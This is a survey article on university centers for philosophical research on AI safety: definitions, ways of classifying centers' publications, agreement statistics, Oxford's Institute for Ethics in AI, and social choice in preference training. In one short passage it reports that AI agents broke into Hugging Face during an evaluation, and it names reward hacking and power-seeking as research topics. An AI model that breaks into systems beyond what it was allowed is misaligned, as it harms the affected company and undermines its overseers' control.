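# University Centers for Philosophical Research on AI Safety Since 2020

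## What these centers are and the terms for comparing them

University centers for philosophical research on AI safety are research units where philosophers, usually with lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists, study the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may do and how to prevent it. They differ widely in the kind of harm they study. Some work on wrongs that AI systems already do in ordinary use, such as a hiring tool that marks down women. Others ask whether more capable systems could escape human control or help someone kill on a large scale, and a few ask whether people could wrong an AI system. A center's name is a poor guide to the harms it studies. For example, the mission of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, according to its *About the Institute*, includes "issues of safety and governance".

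### The parts of a center

A center, whether it is called an institute, lab, initiative or research group, has its own director, staff and money within a university. It usually also has a host department, which tends to set the standard for hiring, decide whether fellows may supervise doctoral students, and hold any permanent posts. Oxford's institute is part of the Faculty of Philosophy. Weinberg (2026) reports in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* that the new Global Priorities Research Group at the London School of Economics (LSE) is part of an existing unit, the Centre for Philosophy of Natural and Social Science.

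An institute like Oxford's has a wide remit and can outlast any one director. A lab is usually one professor and the postdocs and students paid from that professor's grants, so its subject follows the professor's interests and it may move when the professor does. Research groups and initiatives often begin with a single gift for a stated theme. The LSE group focuses mainly on the largest challenges from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

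Not everyone listed on a center's website works for it. Employed fellows draw a salary and do most of their research there. Affiliates normally work elsewhere and let the center use their name without pay, sometimes getting little more than seminar invitations in return. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI lists its research team on one page and its "Honorary Research Affiliates" on another, while *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, a post from the institute, comes from a fellow of a separate Accelerator Fellowship Programme. Crediting a center with every paper by everyone on its website will overrate it and may also misrepresent what it studies, since a famous affiliate can have interests that none of the center's paid researchers share.

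Centers are funded by endowments or fixed-term grants, so their funding differs in how long it lasts as well as in size. With an endowment, the university invests the capital and spends part of the return each year, which can pay for permanent posts. A grant pays for posts only until it runs out. The gift to the LSE group, for example, was $5.3 million. If that sum were invested and 4 percent spent each year, it would provide about $212,000 a year indefinitely, enough for perhaps one or two researchers. Spent over five years, it would provide just over $1 million a year, enough for a small team that would then have to find new money or disband.

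The earliest centers, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, opened before 2020. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI followed in 2021. The newest are the LSE group and the Artificial Consciousness Initiative at the University of Toronto, whose launches Weinberg reported together on October 19, 2026. The field also includes the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto, the MINT Lab in Canberra and Washington, the Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy in New York, the AI & Humanity Lab and the Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre in Hong Kong, and work on the concepts behind safe AI at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

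### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | A question for research |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term AI ethics | The study of wrongs and harms from AI systems in ordinary use, such as loss of privacy, bias, unexplained decisions and effects on work | What explanation does a bank owe to someone whose loan application its model rejected? |
| AI safety | Research on preventing harm from AI systems; some authors restrict it to severe harm from highly capable systems | How can people supervise a system that knows more about the task than they do? |
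| Alignment | Getting an AI system to pursue the goals or follow the values that people intend for it | Whose values should a system follow when its users disagree about right and wrong? |
| Catastrophic risk | The risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or larger | How likely may it be that a model helps someone build a biological weapon before its release becomes wrong? |
| Existential risk | The risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects | Would an AI system with almost any goal have a reason to take power from humans? |

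Existential risks are a subset of catastrophic risks. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population, for example, would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity could recover from it.

Safety and alignment are also distinct, although people often pursue them together. The forum essay *Safe AI and moral AI* defines a system as safe if its behavior does not unduly harm or endanger humans and perhaps other sentient beings, which makes safety conceptually independent of moral alignment. A system that refuses every request harms almost nobody but has no real morals. Conversely, a system that faithfully carries out a warlord's wishes is dangerous because it has the goals its owner intended.

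Philosophers have worked on both sides of this line. D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, survey the research directions where they think philosophers can contribute most. These include giving systems ethical principles, supervising systems more capable than their designers, making models' inner workings comprehensible, and corrigibility, which is roughly a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off.

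### Why AI welfare needs its own category

In every row of the table, the harm falls on people, or at least on beings outside the AI system. Research on moral status is about which beings matter morally for their own sake. Research on AI welfare is about how well or badly things go for an AI system itself, if anything can go well or badly for it, so the harm in question would fall on the system.

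Research on AI welfare fits badly under the other headings. It has no fixed place on a scale of severity, because the wrong in question might affect one chatbot or an enormous number of future systems. It can also conflict with safety. Confining a system, retraining it to change its goals and shutting it down are standard ways of protecting people, but each might wrong a system that had moral status. Classifying AI welfare as AI safety would credit a center with research on protecting humans when its staff were asking what humans owe to machines. AI welfare also fits badly under near-term ethics, because many of its questions concern systems that do not exist yet.

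Andrew Y. Lee, who directs the Artificial Consciousness Initiative, makes a similar distinction. In the statement that Weinberg quotes, Lee lists "the welfare and moral status of artificial systems" and the ethical and safety risks of more capable AI as separate items on the initiative's agenda. Lee adds that the initiative does not presuppose that any AI system is or will be conscious.

### The dispute over what "AI safety" means

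The narrow use of "AI safety" comes from a field that *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that an AI far more intelligent than humans could cause human extinction. In 2016, a well-known paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five technical problems for engineers to work on, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. Politicians later used the phrase more broadly. In remarks that coincided with the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals (Chen, 2023, *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*).

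The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad usage of "AI safety" in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). On their Safety Conception, research counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from building and using AI systems. This covers bias, misinformation and invasions of privacy as well as bioterrorism and runaway agents. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked but apply a narrower one in practice. They reject two narrower definitions. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic risk from future systems. The Engineering Conception limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each is.

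Their definition of AI safety, though the broadest now available, still excludes much of the political philosophy of AI. It covers only work on reducing harm, so it leaves out questions about whether those who wield power through AI do so legitimately and what justice requires for people whom an algorithm has already injured. It also leaves out hopeful work on new forms of political representation.

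Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, a method for working out what a concept ought to be, given what people need it for. They say people need a concept of AI safety that explains why its central research programs belong to one field, and whose use helps to reduce harm from AI.

On the first, they point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special tie to catastrophe. When a language model produces hate speech or bomb-making instructions, the cause is the same: the text its developers trained it on. They see many catastrophic risks as "scaled up" versions of familiar harms. An AI that permanently disempowers citizens by undermining democracy, for example, is an extreme case of something misinformation scholars already study. The Engineering Conception would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents have reason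 to seek power, which has been central to the field from the start. The argument is good for the examples they choose but weaker for autonomous agents with goals of their own, a harm that they acknowledge has no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

Their second argument compares three imaginary research communities. In one, funders rank projects only by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and governments consult experts on the same basis. In the others, projects automatically lose priority if they concern everyday harms or use no engineering methods. The first community should prevent more harm because it doesn't rule out good projects in advance. If only work on catastrophic risk counts as safety research, two papers could report the same experiment on a present-day model, and only the one that adds a claim about future systems would qualify. Those who add such claims will mostly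 be people who already believed in catastrophic risk. Companies could also advertise their concern for safety in some distant future while resisting regulation now.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a broad field would not neglect catastrophe, but would only stop giving it automatic priority. Work on catastrophe will still come first if it prevents the most harm, though they suspect that it does not.

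The best reply to them, I would put it, starts from that answer. 

The broad community does well in the comparison because its members are assumed to rank every project by the harm it would prevent. A definition cannot make them do this, because it only settles who belongs to a field. Actual funders and hiring committees divide the money by habit, fashion and how easily they can see results. They may favor work on harms with living victims and measurable outcomes even where a rare disaster deserves more effort. A specialist field also does not have to waste anything, provided that other fields look after the rest, just as cardiologists do not neglect cancer by leaving it to oncologists.

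Fearnley and Habli (2025) add material for this reply in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, although they decline to say whether the widening of "safety" is progress overall. They start from safety science, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. The concept has spread beyond this to systemic injustice, milder psychological harm and existential risk, so those who focus on catastrophe cannot claim the original meaning either. The benefits they see include risk management that considers the whole range of harms. The drawbacks include an overloaded discipline and a word that may cease to mean anything definite. Merging safety with other good properties can also hide the trade-offs between them. They quote John Tasioulas, then director of Oxford's institute, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit stretched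 safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun".

Paper counts partly show how far the narrow usage has prevailed in practice. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. Some of that gap results from the sorting, because the researchers defined safety narrowly and put each paper in only one class, so a paper mainly about discrimination would normally count as ethics. The rising share does not prove that safety research displaced ethics research, since the yearly number of papers nearly tripled over the same period. The figures do support Harding and Kirk-Giannini's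 complaint that the two literatures rarely connect.

Comparing centers is neither of the two purposes Harding and Kirk-Giannini had in mind, and under their method a different purpose may call for a different concept. Their definition would accurately place nearly every center in this field under AI safety, but that would barely help a job applicant or funder tell the centers apart. It is more useful to compare centers by how much of their work concerns catastrophic risk or alignment.

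### Why dates no longer separate the near-term from the catastrophic

For some years, "near-term" was used literally, to separate ethicists' work on systems already on the market from safety researchers' worries about systems that nobody had built. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) described AI safety as a nascent community that had no independent conference and was "facing debates over when and if their concerns will manifest".

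In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Outside researchers examined the incident in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It was not a catastrophe, and people disagree about what it means for the future. *Is AI becoming feral?*, by the Oxford researchers Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, describes the facts as often contested and cites their colleague Ciaran Martin, who thinks fears of a "cyber-Armageddon" are overdone. Even if such fears are overdone, philosophers who write about the control of AI agents now have real cases to study.

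Scholars of near-term AI ethics also write about existential risk. In *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), professors of data ethics and of technology regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, discuss what the public should demand of companies that warn of existential risk from their own products. The two fields still differ in the kind and scale of harm they study. A study of voter profiling in the 2040 elections would belong to near-term AI ethics, while a study of whether a model on sale today could help someone start a pandemic belongs to research on catastrophic risk.

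## How to find out what a center works on

To judge a center by its work, an outsider can go through its mission statement, publication list, staff page, funding record and events programme, in that order.

### The five sources

A center's mission statement gives the director's account of its purpose. The philosopher Seth Lazar founded and directs the MINT Lab, whose website opens with the threat that powerful AI poses to liberal democracy. It then lists three projects: "normative competence" (whether an AI system can recognize and act on the reasons that apply to it), the governance of AI agents, and political philosophy for a time when AI can do most of what people do with a computer. This shows that the lab's main concern is political. But directors write mission statements for deans, funders and applicants, so they tend to mention every topic that might interest any of those readers,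 and they seldom separate plans from finished work.

The publication list is the best single source, because a paper takes months of work and someone outside the center has usually reviewed it. A reader can take every item from a fixed period, look up its abstract and assign it to one of the five classes defined below. The MINT Lab adds a one-line summary to each title, but the list for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI on the University of Oxford website gives only authors, titles and venues. The Oxford list also mixes articles with blog posts, drafts and white papers, and includes one book on privacy both in print and as an audiobook. To compare centers fairly, the reader needs to decide which of these count as publications and apply the same rule to every center. Publication lists also lag behind the work, since a philosophy article can take years to go from first draft to print.

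A reader can use the staff page to work out whose papers to count and what the center may publish next. In March 2026 the MINT Lab listed 23 people under "Team". Ten were visiting fellows or students, five were doctoral students and three were research assistants. The other five were Lazar, three research fellows and a research engineer. The page also listed 34 affiliates and 30 alumni. Job titles don't show what someone is working on, so it helps to check each person's latest papers and appointments. Iman Ferestade, a doctoral student at the lab, has published on computation in engineering simulations but in November 2025 won a place on a training program for alignment researchers, a change of direction that no publication list would show yet.

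Funding determines which work can continue. It is listed in annual reports, the grant databases of research councils and foundations, and the acknowledgments of papers. For example, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) acknowledges a grant for Kasirzadeh's part of the work from the AI2050 program at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. This grant is good evidence of what Kasirzadeh works on, but only weak evidence of what her colleagues do. Applicants also describe projects in the funder's terms, so a grant for work on catastrophic risks may pay for papers on less severe ones.

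The events programme is the most up-to-date source, because a center can organize a workshop much faster than its staff can publish a book. It is also the easiest to overrate, so a recurring topic deserves more weight than a single lecture. For example, the MINT Lab's website lists workshops on sociotechnical AI safety in November 2023 and June 2024, and a retreat on it in May 2025. Researchers who take this approach look for the sources of AI risk in institutions and people as well as in the model.

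When the sources disagree, which one to trust depends on the decision. A funder assessing past work should go by the publications. A philosopher considering a three-year post has more reason to look at the current fellows and when their funding ends, since the people who wrote the best papers may have left.

### The classification rule

Each item goes into exactly one class. The reader goes down this list and stops at the first class that fits what the item is mainly about:

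1. Moral status of AI, including AI welfare
2. Catastrophic risk
3. Alignment, including the choice of values for a system to follow
4. Near-term AI ethics
5. Other philosophy, which takes whatever is left, including stray items from law and social science

"Mainly" refers to the conclusion the authors defend, not to the worry they mention in their opening sentence. The distinction affects many papers. In their survey of conference papers, Silva and Oduro used a language model to judge how central safety was to each of 3,172 papers that had passed a first screening as safety research. They dropped those where it was only a side note, leaving 2,182.

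Moral status comes first because researchers have classified it differently. Silva and Oduro's scheme treats AI welfare as a branch of safety, while Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, instructed their language model to treat the moral status of AI as ethics. A center that works on little else would look like a safety center under the first scheme and an ethics center under the second.

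Some items will fit the rule badly. An item is borderline if its main claim belongs in another class but a substantial part of its argument bears directly on catastrophic risk or alignment. Let R be the number of items on catastrophic risk, A the number on alignment, B the number of borderline items and N the number of all items on the list. Then:

- strict count = (R + A) / N
- generous count = (R + A + B) / N

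A wide gap between the two counts means that the verdict on the center depends on how one reads a handful of papers.

Four items from the MINT and Oxford lists illustrate the rule. A MINT paper on military AI cyber agents concludes that such agents open a credible path to catastrophe, so it belongs under catastrophic risk and in the strict count, though its focus on weapons might suggest near-term AI ethics. This classification applies even though the agents may be doing exactly what an army wants.

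Oxford lists a preprint by Vincent Conitzer and others on social choice in alignment. The paper is about how to align an AI system when the people giving feedback on it disagree, so it too belongs in the strict count. It could be mistaken for political philosophy because it draws on social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, for instance by voting.

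Yuval Shany's article on meaningful human control of autonomous weapons, also on the Oxford list, is harder to place. "Meaningful human control" is the demand that a person, and not just the machine, decide when to use force. Shany writes about the limits of law, which points to near-term AI ethics, but whether people can keep control of autonomous systems is also a central question in research on catastrophic risk. Keywords don't settle the classification, because Roytburg and Miller list "meaningful human control" among their ethics terms and "loss of control" and "AI weaponization" among their safety terms. The article goes under near-term AI ethics as a borderline item, so only the generous count includes it.

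The last item is a MINT paper in favor of AI agents controlled by users rather than by platform companies. It is near-term AI ethics and enters neither count, because its objection is that platform companies would use their agents to deepen surveillance and lock customers in. Those are harms of ordinary commercial use, and they could occur even if an agent followed its owner's intentions perfectly. Of the four decisions, this is the one that another reader is most likely to challenge, since the paper also asks whose goals an agent should serve, which one could call an alignment question.

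### Checking the classification with a second reader

A second reader should classify the same list by the same written rule without seeing the first reader's answers. Cohen's kappa then measures how much the two agree beyond chance. It is 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 if they agree on everything.

Take an invented list of 30 items. Reader A marks 7 of them as catastrophic risk or alignment and reader B marks 5, with 4 items in common. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

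| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| A: no | 1 | 22 | 23 |
| Total | 5 | 25 | 30 |

The readers agree on the 4 items that both marked and the 22 that neither marked. Observed agreement is therefore 26/30, or 0.867.

Suppose each reader had marked as many items as before but picked them at random. Both would say yes to an item with probability 7/30 × 5/30 = 0.039, and both would say no with probability 23/30 × 25/30 = 0.639. Expected agreement is the sum of these, 0.678.

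Kappa is the agreement gained over chance, divided by the most that anyone could have gained:

κ = (0.867 − 0.678) / (1 − 0.678) = 0.189 / 0.322 ≈ 0.59

On the usual scale, which Silva and Oduro follow, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial, and values above 0.80 are almost perfect. By this scale, a pair of readers who agreed on 87 percent of a list had only moderate agreement, because most of the items, such as a paper on privacy law, were easy for both to reject. They agreed on half of the 8 items that at least one of them marked.

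Kappa can also understate agreement when one answer dominates. When Silva and Oduro checked how central safety or ethics was to each paper, two language models agreed 85 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.46 because 77 percent of the papers passed. They therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable in such cases. AC1 was 0.79 for their check and would be 0.80 for the invented list. It is best to publish the whole two-by-two table so that readers can calculate either figure.

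Thirty items is also a very small sample, so the rough 95 percent interval around the kappa of 0.59 runs from about 0.2 to nearly 1. If reader B had marked one more of A's items, kappa would have risen to 0.71 and the agreement would count as substantial. On a list this short, a low kappa is a good reason to rewrite the rule, but a high kappa is only weak evidence that the rule is reliable. Measures of agreement also can't detect a mistake that both readers make, which may happen if they trained in the same department.

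The readers should calculate kappa before discussing their differences. In this example, they disagree on four items. Suppose they then agree that one is about alignment and another is not, but cannot agree on the other two, which become borderline. The strict count is then 5/30, or 17 percent, and the generous count is 7/30, or 23 percent.

### Errors and their direction

A second reader will not catch mistakes in the list itself or in what people infer from the rest of the website. Most of these mistakes bias the result in a predictable direction.

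Judging a center by its name leads readers to overestimate its risk research if the name includes "catastrophic" and underestimate it if the name includes "ethics". Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, for example, lists Curran's article on longtermism and catastrophic risk and Conitzer's work on alignment.

Counting affiliates as staff overstates a center's output and makes it harder to tell what the center works on. Jacqueline Harding, who proposed the broad definition of AI safety with Kirk-Giannini, is an affiliate of the MINT Lab. The lab does not list their paper, but anyone who counted the work of all 34 affiliates would credit the lab with it. The lab does list an article on moral agency written solely by Jen Semler, who is now an affiliate. Whether to count it depends on the post Semler held at the time, which should be clear from the affiliation printed on the article.

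Counting the same paper for two centers inflates the total for the field, though each center's share may still be about right. Lazar is a professor at both Johns Hopkins and the Australian National University, so a survey by university could count each of his papers twice. Crediting each center with half of a shared paper avoids this.

Outdated pages still list people who have left, which overstates the size of the staff, and omit the newest papers. Safety has been taking a growing share of conference papers, so the missing papers may well deal with it more than the older ones do. An outdated page will therefore understate a center's work on risk more often than overstate it.

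Judging a center's research by its talks leads to overestimates, because speakers often talk about what the organizers want to hear, and a lecture can be a summary of other people's research. Lazar gave talks on catastrophic AI risk in February, March and June 2024, and in March the lab held a workshop on the subject in Canberra. The events and news alone would suggest that a series of papers was coming, but by early 2026 the lab's list had only one that was mainly about a route to catastrophe, the paper on cyber agents.

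Bias in a list that the center selected itself is harder to correct for, because it depends on what the center wants to advertise. Neglect can also distort a list. In May 2026, the Oxford list had nothing from 2022. It also included articles unrelated to AI, such as one on supererogatory rescues (rescues beyond what duty requires). Including such articles lowers the share of every other subject. If 6 of the 30 papers on a list are about risk, they make up 20 percent of it, but adding 15 articles on other subjects lowers that to 13 percent. To correct for these distortions, a reader can compare the center's list with the complete publication lists of two or three staff members.

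### Two studies of the wider literature

Researchers have used similar methods on thousands of papers, and their results depend just as heavily on the rule.

To measure how often safety and ethics researchers write together, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, five on language processing and three on ethics or trustworthy systems. They filtered these with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. On a test set of 225 papers, the keywords caught 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but they matched many irrelevant ones too, with false positive rates of 41 and 56 percent. So they had a language model screen the 11,831 papers that passed the filter, which left 6,442. By keywords, 2,874 of these were purely safety, 2,959 purely ethics and 609 mixed.

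They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of the links among the remaining 4,564 authors, 83.1 percent joined people on the same side, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if two groups of equal size mixed at random. They write of authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but by their own scoring 51 percent of these authors had keywords from both fields. An author with only safety keywords and one with only ethics keywords could never have written together, since a joint paper would have given both the same keywords. The 83.1 percent figure supports only the weaker claim that people who lean one way mostly write with others who lean the same way.

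Roytburg and Miller's claim that a few people connect the two fields is weaker. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of this concentration would exist in the same network without any divide. They also found that chains of up to five co-authorships connected only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with an expected 21.5 percent. Such chains connected an even smaller share of pairs of ethics researchers, 15.0 percent.

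To check the language model, two people classified 120 of its decisions and agreed on 111. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so that figure appears to be the observed agreement rate, and the true kappa must be lower.

The definition of safety had a much larger effect than disagreements of that size. Silva and Oduro put 4,317 of the same papers through their own screening. Their results matched 81 percent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27 percent of the safety labels. Of the papers Roytburg and Miller had called safety, 31 percent went to a separate class for reliability and explanation and 32 percent to general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller had, for instance, counted robustness as safety whether or not the system was highly capable.

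Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh studied what kinds of risk published AI safety research addresses. On November 1, 2023, they searched two large indexes of academic literature for papers that combined a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117. They kept 383 after excluding papers that were not mainly about AI, showed no clear concern with making it safe, or applied only to one narrow use.

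Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh read these papers in full and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with systems that fail on noisy data or outliers. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included the few papers on existential risk. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) adds that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested concrete ways of reducing a risk. She and Gyevnar conclude that AI safety continues ordinary safety engineering and that people shouldn't equate it with preventing extinction.

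Their evidence shows that a large engineering literature exists under the heading of safety. It is weaker evidence of each topic's share of the field, because a search for "robust" will find many papers on robustness. Their search also left out most preprints and all online forums, where, as they acknowledge, much of the discussion takes place. They admit that their labeling may be biased but expect the effect to be minimal with so many papers. However, a large sample averages out random errors without correcting a consistent bias.

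In a follow-up, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers were the complete proceedings of two conferences. The safety papers were the earlier 383 plus 1,397 more, which they collected mainly from the websites of organizations known for safety research, including university centers such as the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute. They removed papers that were not about AI safety and acknowledge that selection bias may remain. Readers can learn from this collection what those institutes' safety papers are about, but not how much of each institute's work is on safety, because everything else its staff wrote is missing.

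## Oxford: the Institute for Ethics in AI

Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI mentions safety in its mission statement, but very few of its listed publications are about safety. The institute's origins and its directors' interests partly explain why.

### The donation and the two directors

In 2019 the American financier Stephen A. Schwarzman gave Oxford £150 million, the university's largest single gift since the Renaissance. The institute's first director, John Tasioulas, said in the Blog of the APA's *Interview with John Tasioulas* (2022) that the gift was for a new building to house nearly all of Oxford's humanities departments, as well as for a cultural programme and the institute. The £150 million therefore does not show the institute's own budget. Tasioulas, a moral and legal philosopher, arrived from King's College London in October 2020, and the institute opened the following year.

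He wanted its members to hold established posts in the Faculty of Philosophy and not to depend on "soft money", so that other Oxford philosophers would accept them as peers. By November 2022 the institute had filled three of its five permanent posts and had four postdoctoral fellows.

Tasioulas told the Blog of the APA that the institute should bring the rigor of the humanities to the ethical problems of AI, from autonomous weapons to its effect on people's sense of dignity. He also wanted philosophers to work closely with computer scientists, because the field was "rife with hype and fear-mongering" and it was important not to speculate about what is not feasible. That advice would probably have steered a young philosopher away from much of the literature on existential risk. When the interviewer called the stakes existential, Tasioulas replied that success would mean contributing to a democratic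 culture in which informed citizens deliberate about AI, climate change and nuclear proliferation.

Edward Harcourt, who works on ethics and the philosophy of mind, became interim director for a 12-month term. By August 2026 the institute had dropped "interim" from his title on its website. At the institute, he studies how human values should shape AI and what is unique to human beings. The institute's *AI and humanity* asks, among other questions, whether a machine can tell anybody anything, or whether telling is partly a relationship between people. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) argues that exposing companies' superficial ethical labels is not enough, because people can also use criticism of AI to avoid responsibility for the values that AI systems embody.

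### Medical ethics as a model

The Institute for Ethics in AI says that philosophers made a major contribution to medical ethics 40 years ago and that it wants to do the same for AI. Philosophers in that period helped write rules that doctors and scientists had to follow. Mary Warnock, for example, chaired the committee whose 1984 report became the basis of British law on embryo research.

Tasioulas also warns that medical ethics becomes thin and bureaucratic when its practitioners lose touch with philosophy and mostly sit on committees. Warnock, Onora O'Neill and the field's other leading figures treated medical ethics as one part of a much broader philosophical program. Tasioulas thinks AI ethics faces a difficulty that medical ethics did not, because AI affects medicine, law, the arts and war, and nobody can credibly be an ethical expert on all of them.

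The comparison with medical ethics suits near-term AI ethics better than catastrophic risk. Much of that field concerns an identifiable patient, who can give or refuse consent, and a licensed professional with duties to that patient. A bank's use of a model to reject a loan application is similar enough for the same ideas to help. But a model that could help someone start a pandemic puts at risk millions of people who have no dealings with its developer. The rules for nuclear power and for research on dangerous pathogens are closer precedents for that case.

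### What the publication list contains

In May 2026 the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Research* page listed 58 publications: 6 from 2021, none from 2022, 11 from 2023, 13 from 2024, 21 from 2025 and 7 from 2026. Two of them (3 percent) pass the strict test: the paper by Conitzer and others on social choice and Emma Curran's article "Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk". Eight of the titles contain the word "privacy".

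Curran is a departmental lecturer who works on the aggregation of risk and on obligations to people in the far future. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and aggregation means adding up the interests of different people. The case for spending money on catastrophic risk often depends on aggregation, because each future person would gain only a tiny chance of a benefit but there may be an enormous number of them. Judging by its title, the article is about catastrophic risk in general, not AI in particular. A reader who considered it pure moral theory would put it under "other philosophy" and lower the strict count to one.

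By title, eleven more items could be borderline:

| Items | Number | Possible link to catastrophic risk or alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Linda Eggert's "Autonomised harming" and "Rethinking Meaningful Human Control"; Yuval Shany's two articles on autonomous weapons | 4 | Human control over machines that can kill |
| Papers on game theory and decision theory that Conitzer co-wrote | 3 | How artificial agents might choose and interact |
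| *Moral AI*, a book by Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer | 1 | Building moral values into AI |
| Isabelle Ferreras's blog post on corporate governance | 1 | Safe development by AI companies |
| Charlotte Unruh's article on doing harm and long-term consequences | 1 | Duties to future people |
| A paper by Carina Prunkl and others on impact statements for AI research | 1 | Anticipating harm before publication |

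That makes the generous count 13/58, or 22 percent. This is an upper limit, since one cannot tell from a title whether a substantial part of the argument bears on risk, and a reader of all eleven would probably remove several. Eggert, for example, has six items on the list. Most of them deal with general questions about harming, rescuing and compensating people, and the two in the table apply such questions to machines. Those two may well concern a soldier's or a manufacturer's responsibility more than the danger of losing control.

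The list also has no entries from 2022, when Tasioulas published his main statement of what AI ethics should be, *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*. Two 2025 papers by Philipp Koralus, who holds a chair at the institute, appear on the institute's *Philosophy to code* page but not on the main list. The list includes several blog posts but omits one that Shany co-wrote for the institute's *AI Ethics at Oxford Blog* in March 2026. That post discusses the constitution for Claude, the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its model should behave. Adding these four items, and counting the blog post as alignment, would raise the strict count only to 3/62, or 5 percent.

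The institute's current *Publications* page had the same 58 entries in late July 2026. Its *Research priorities* page includes "the upstream challenges of building AI that reflects human needs and values", which means alignment, but only one listed paper is clearly about that, and its Oxford author has since left. The *Institute team* page did not list Tasioulas, Conitzer or Eggert in August 2026. It listed six postdoctoral fellows, who work on children's agency, criminal justice, the regulation of high-risk uses, trust, artificial minds, and responsibility in groups of humans and AI agents. Oxford also had separate institutes for existential risk, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, which may have given this one less reason to hire in that area.

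### Alignment as a voting problem

The one clear alignment paper on the list, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), addresses a philosophical question about how companies train their models. It came out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. Only one of its twelve authors, Vincent Conitzer, belonged to the Oxford institute, and he also worked at Carnegie Mellon, so crediting the whole paper to Oxford is generous.

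They discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers have a language model write several answers to the same prompt, then show people two answers at a time and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a numerical score and tends to score the preferred answers higher. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores.

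The usual way of fitting the scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training on people's choices treats them as noisy measurements of quality on a single scale. This works well enough when one answer is accurate and the other is not. But when people disagree because their values differ, training still produces one set of scores, so the developers have combined conflicting preferences without choosing how.

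Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to report a friend for tax fraud. Answer A advises reporting the friend, B sets out the considerations without giving advice, and C advises talking to the friend first. Three people rank the answers:

- Person 1 thinks fraud should have consequences and dislikes delay: A, B, C.
- Person 2 doesn't want a chatbot to give moral advice, least of all harsh advice: B, C, A.
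- Person 3 wants definite advice, preferably gentle: C, A, B.

Each of the three is consistent, but two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preference is circular.

No set of scores can fit this. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a two-thirds majority only when the preferred answer scores about 0.69 higher than the other. A would then have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A, which would put A 2.08 points above itself. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, so training doesn't change which answer the chatbot favors.

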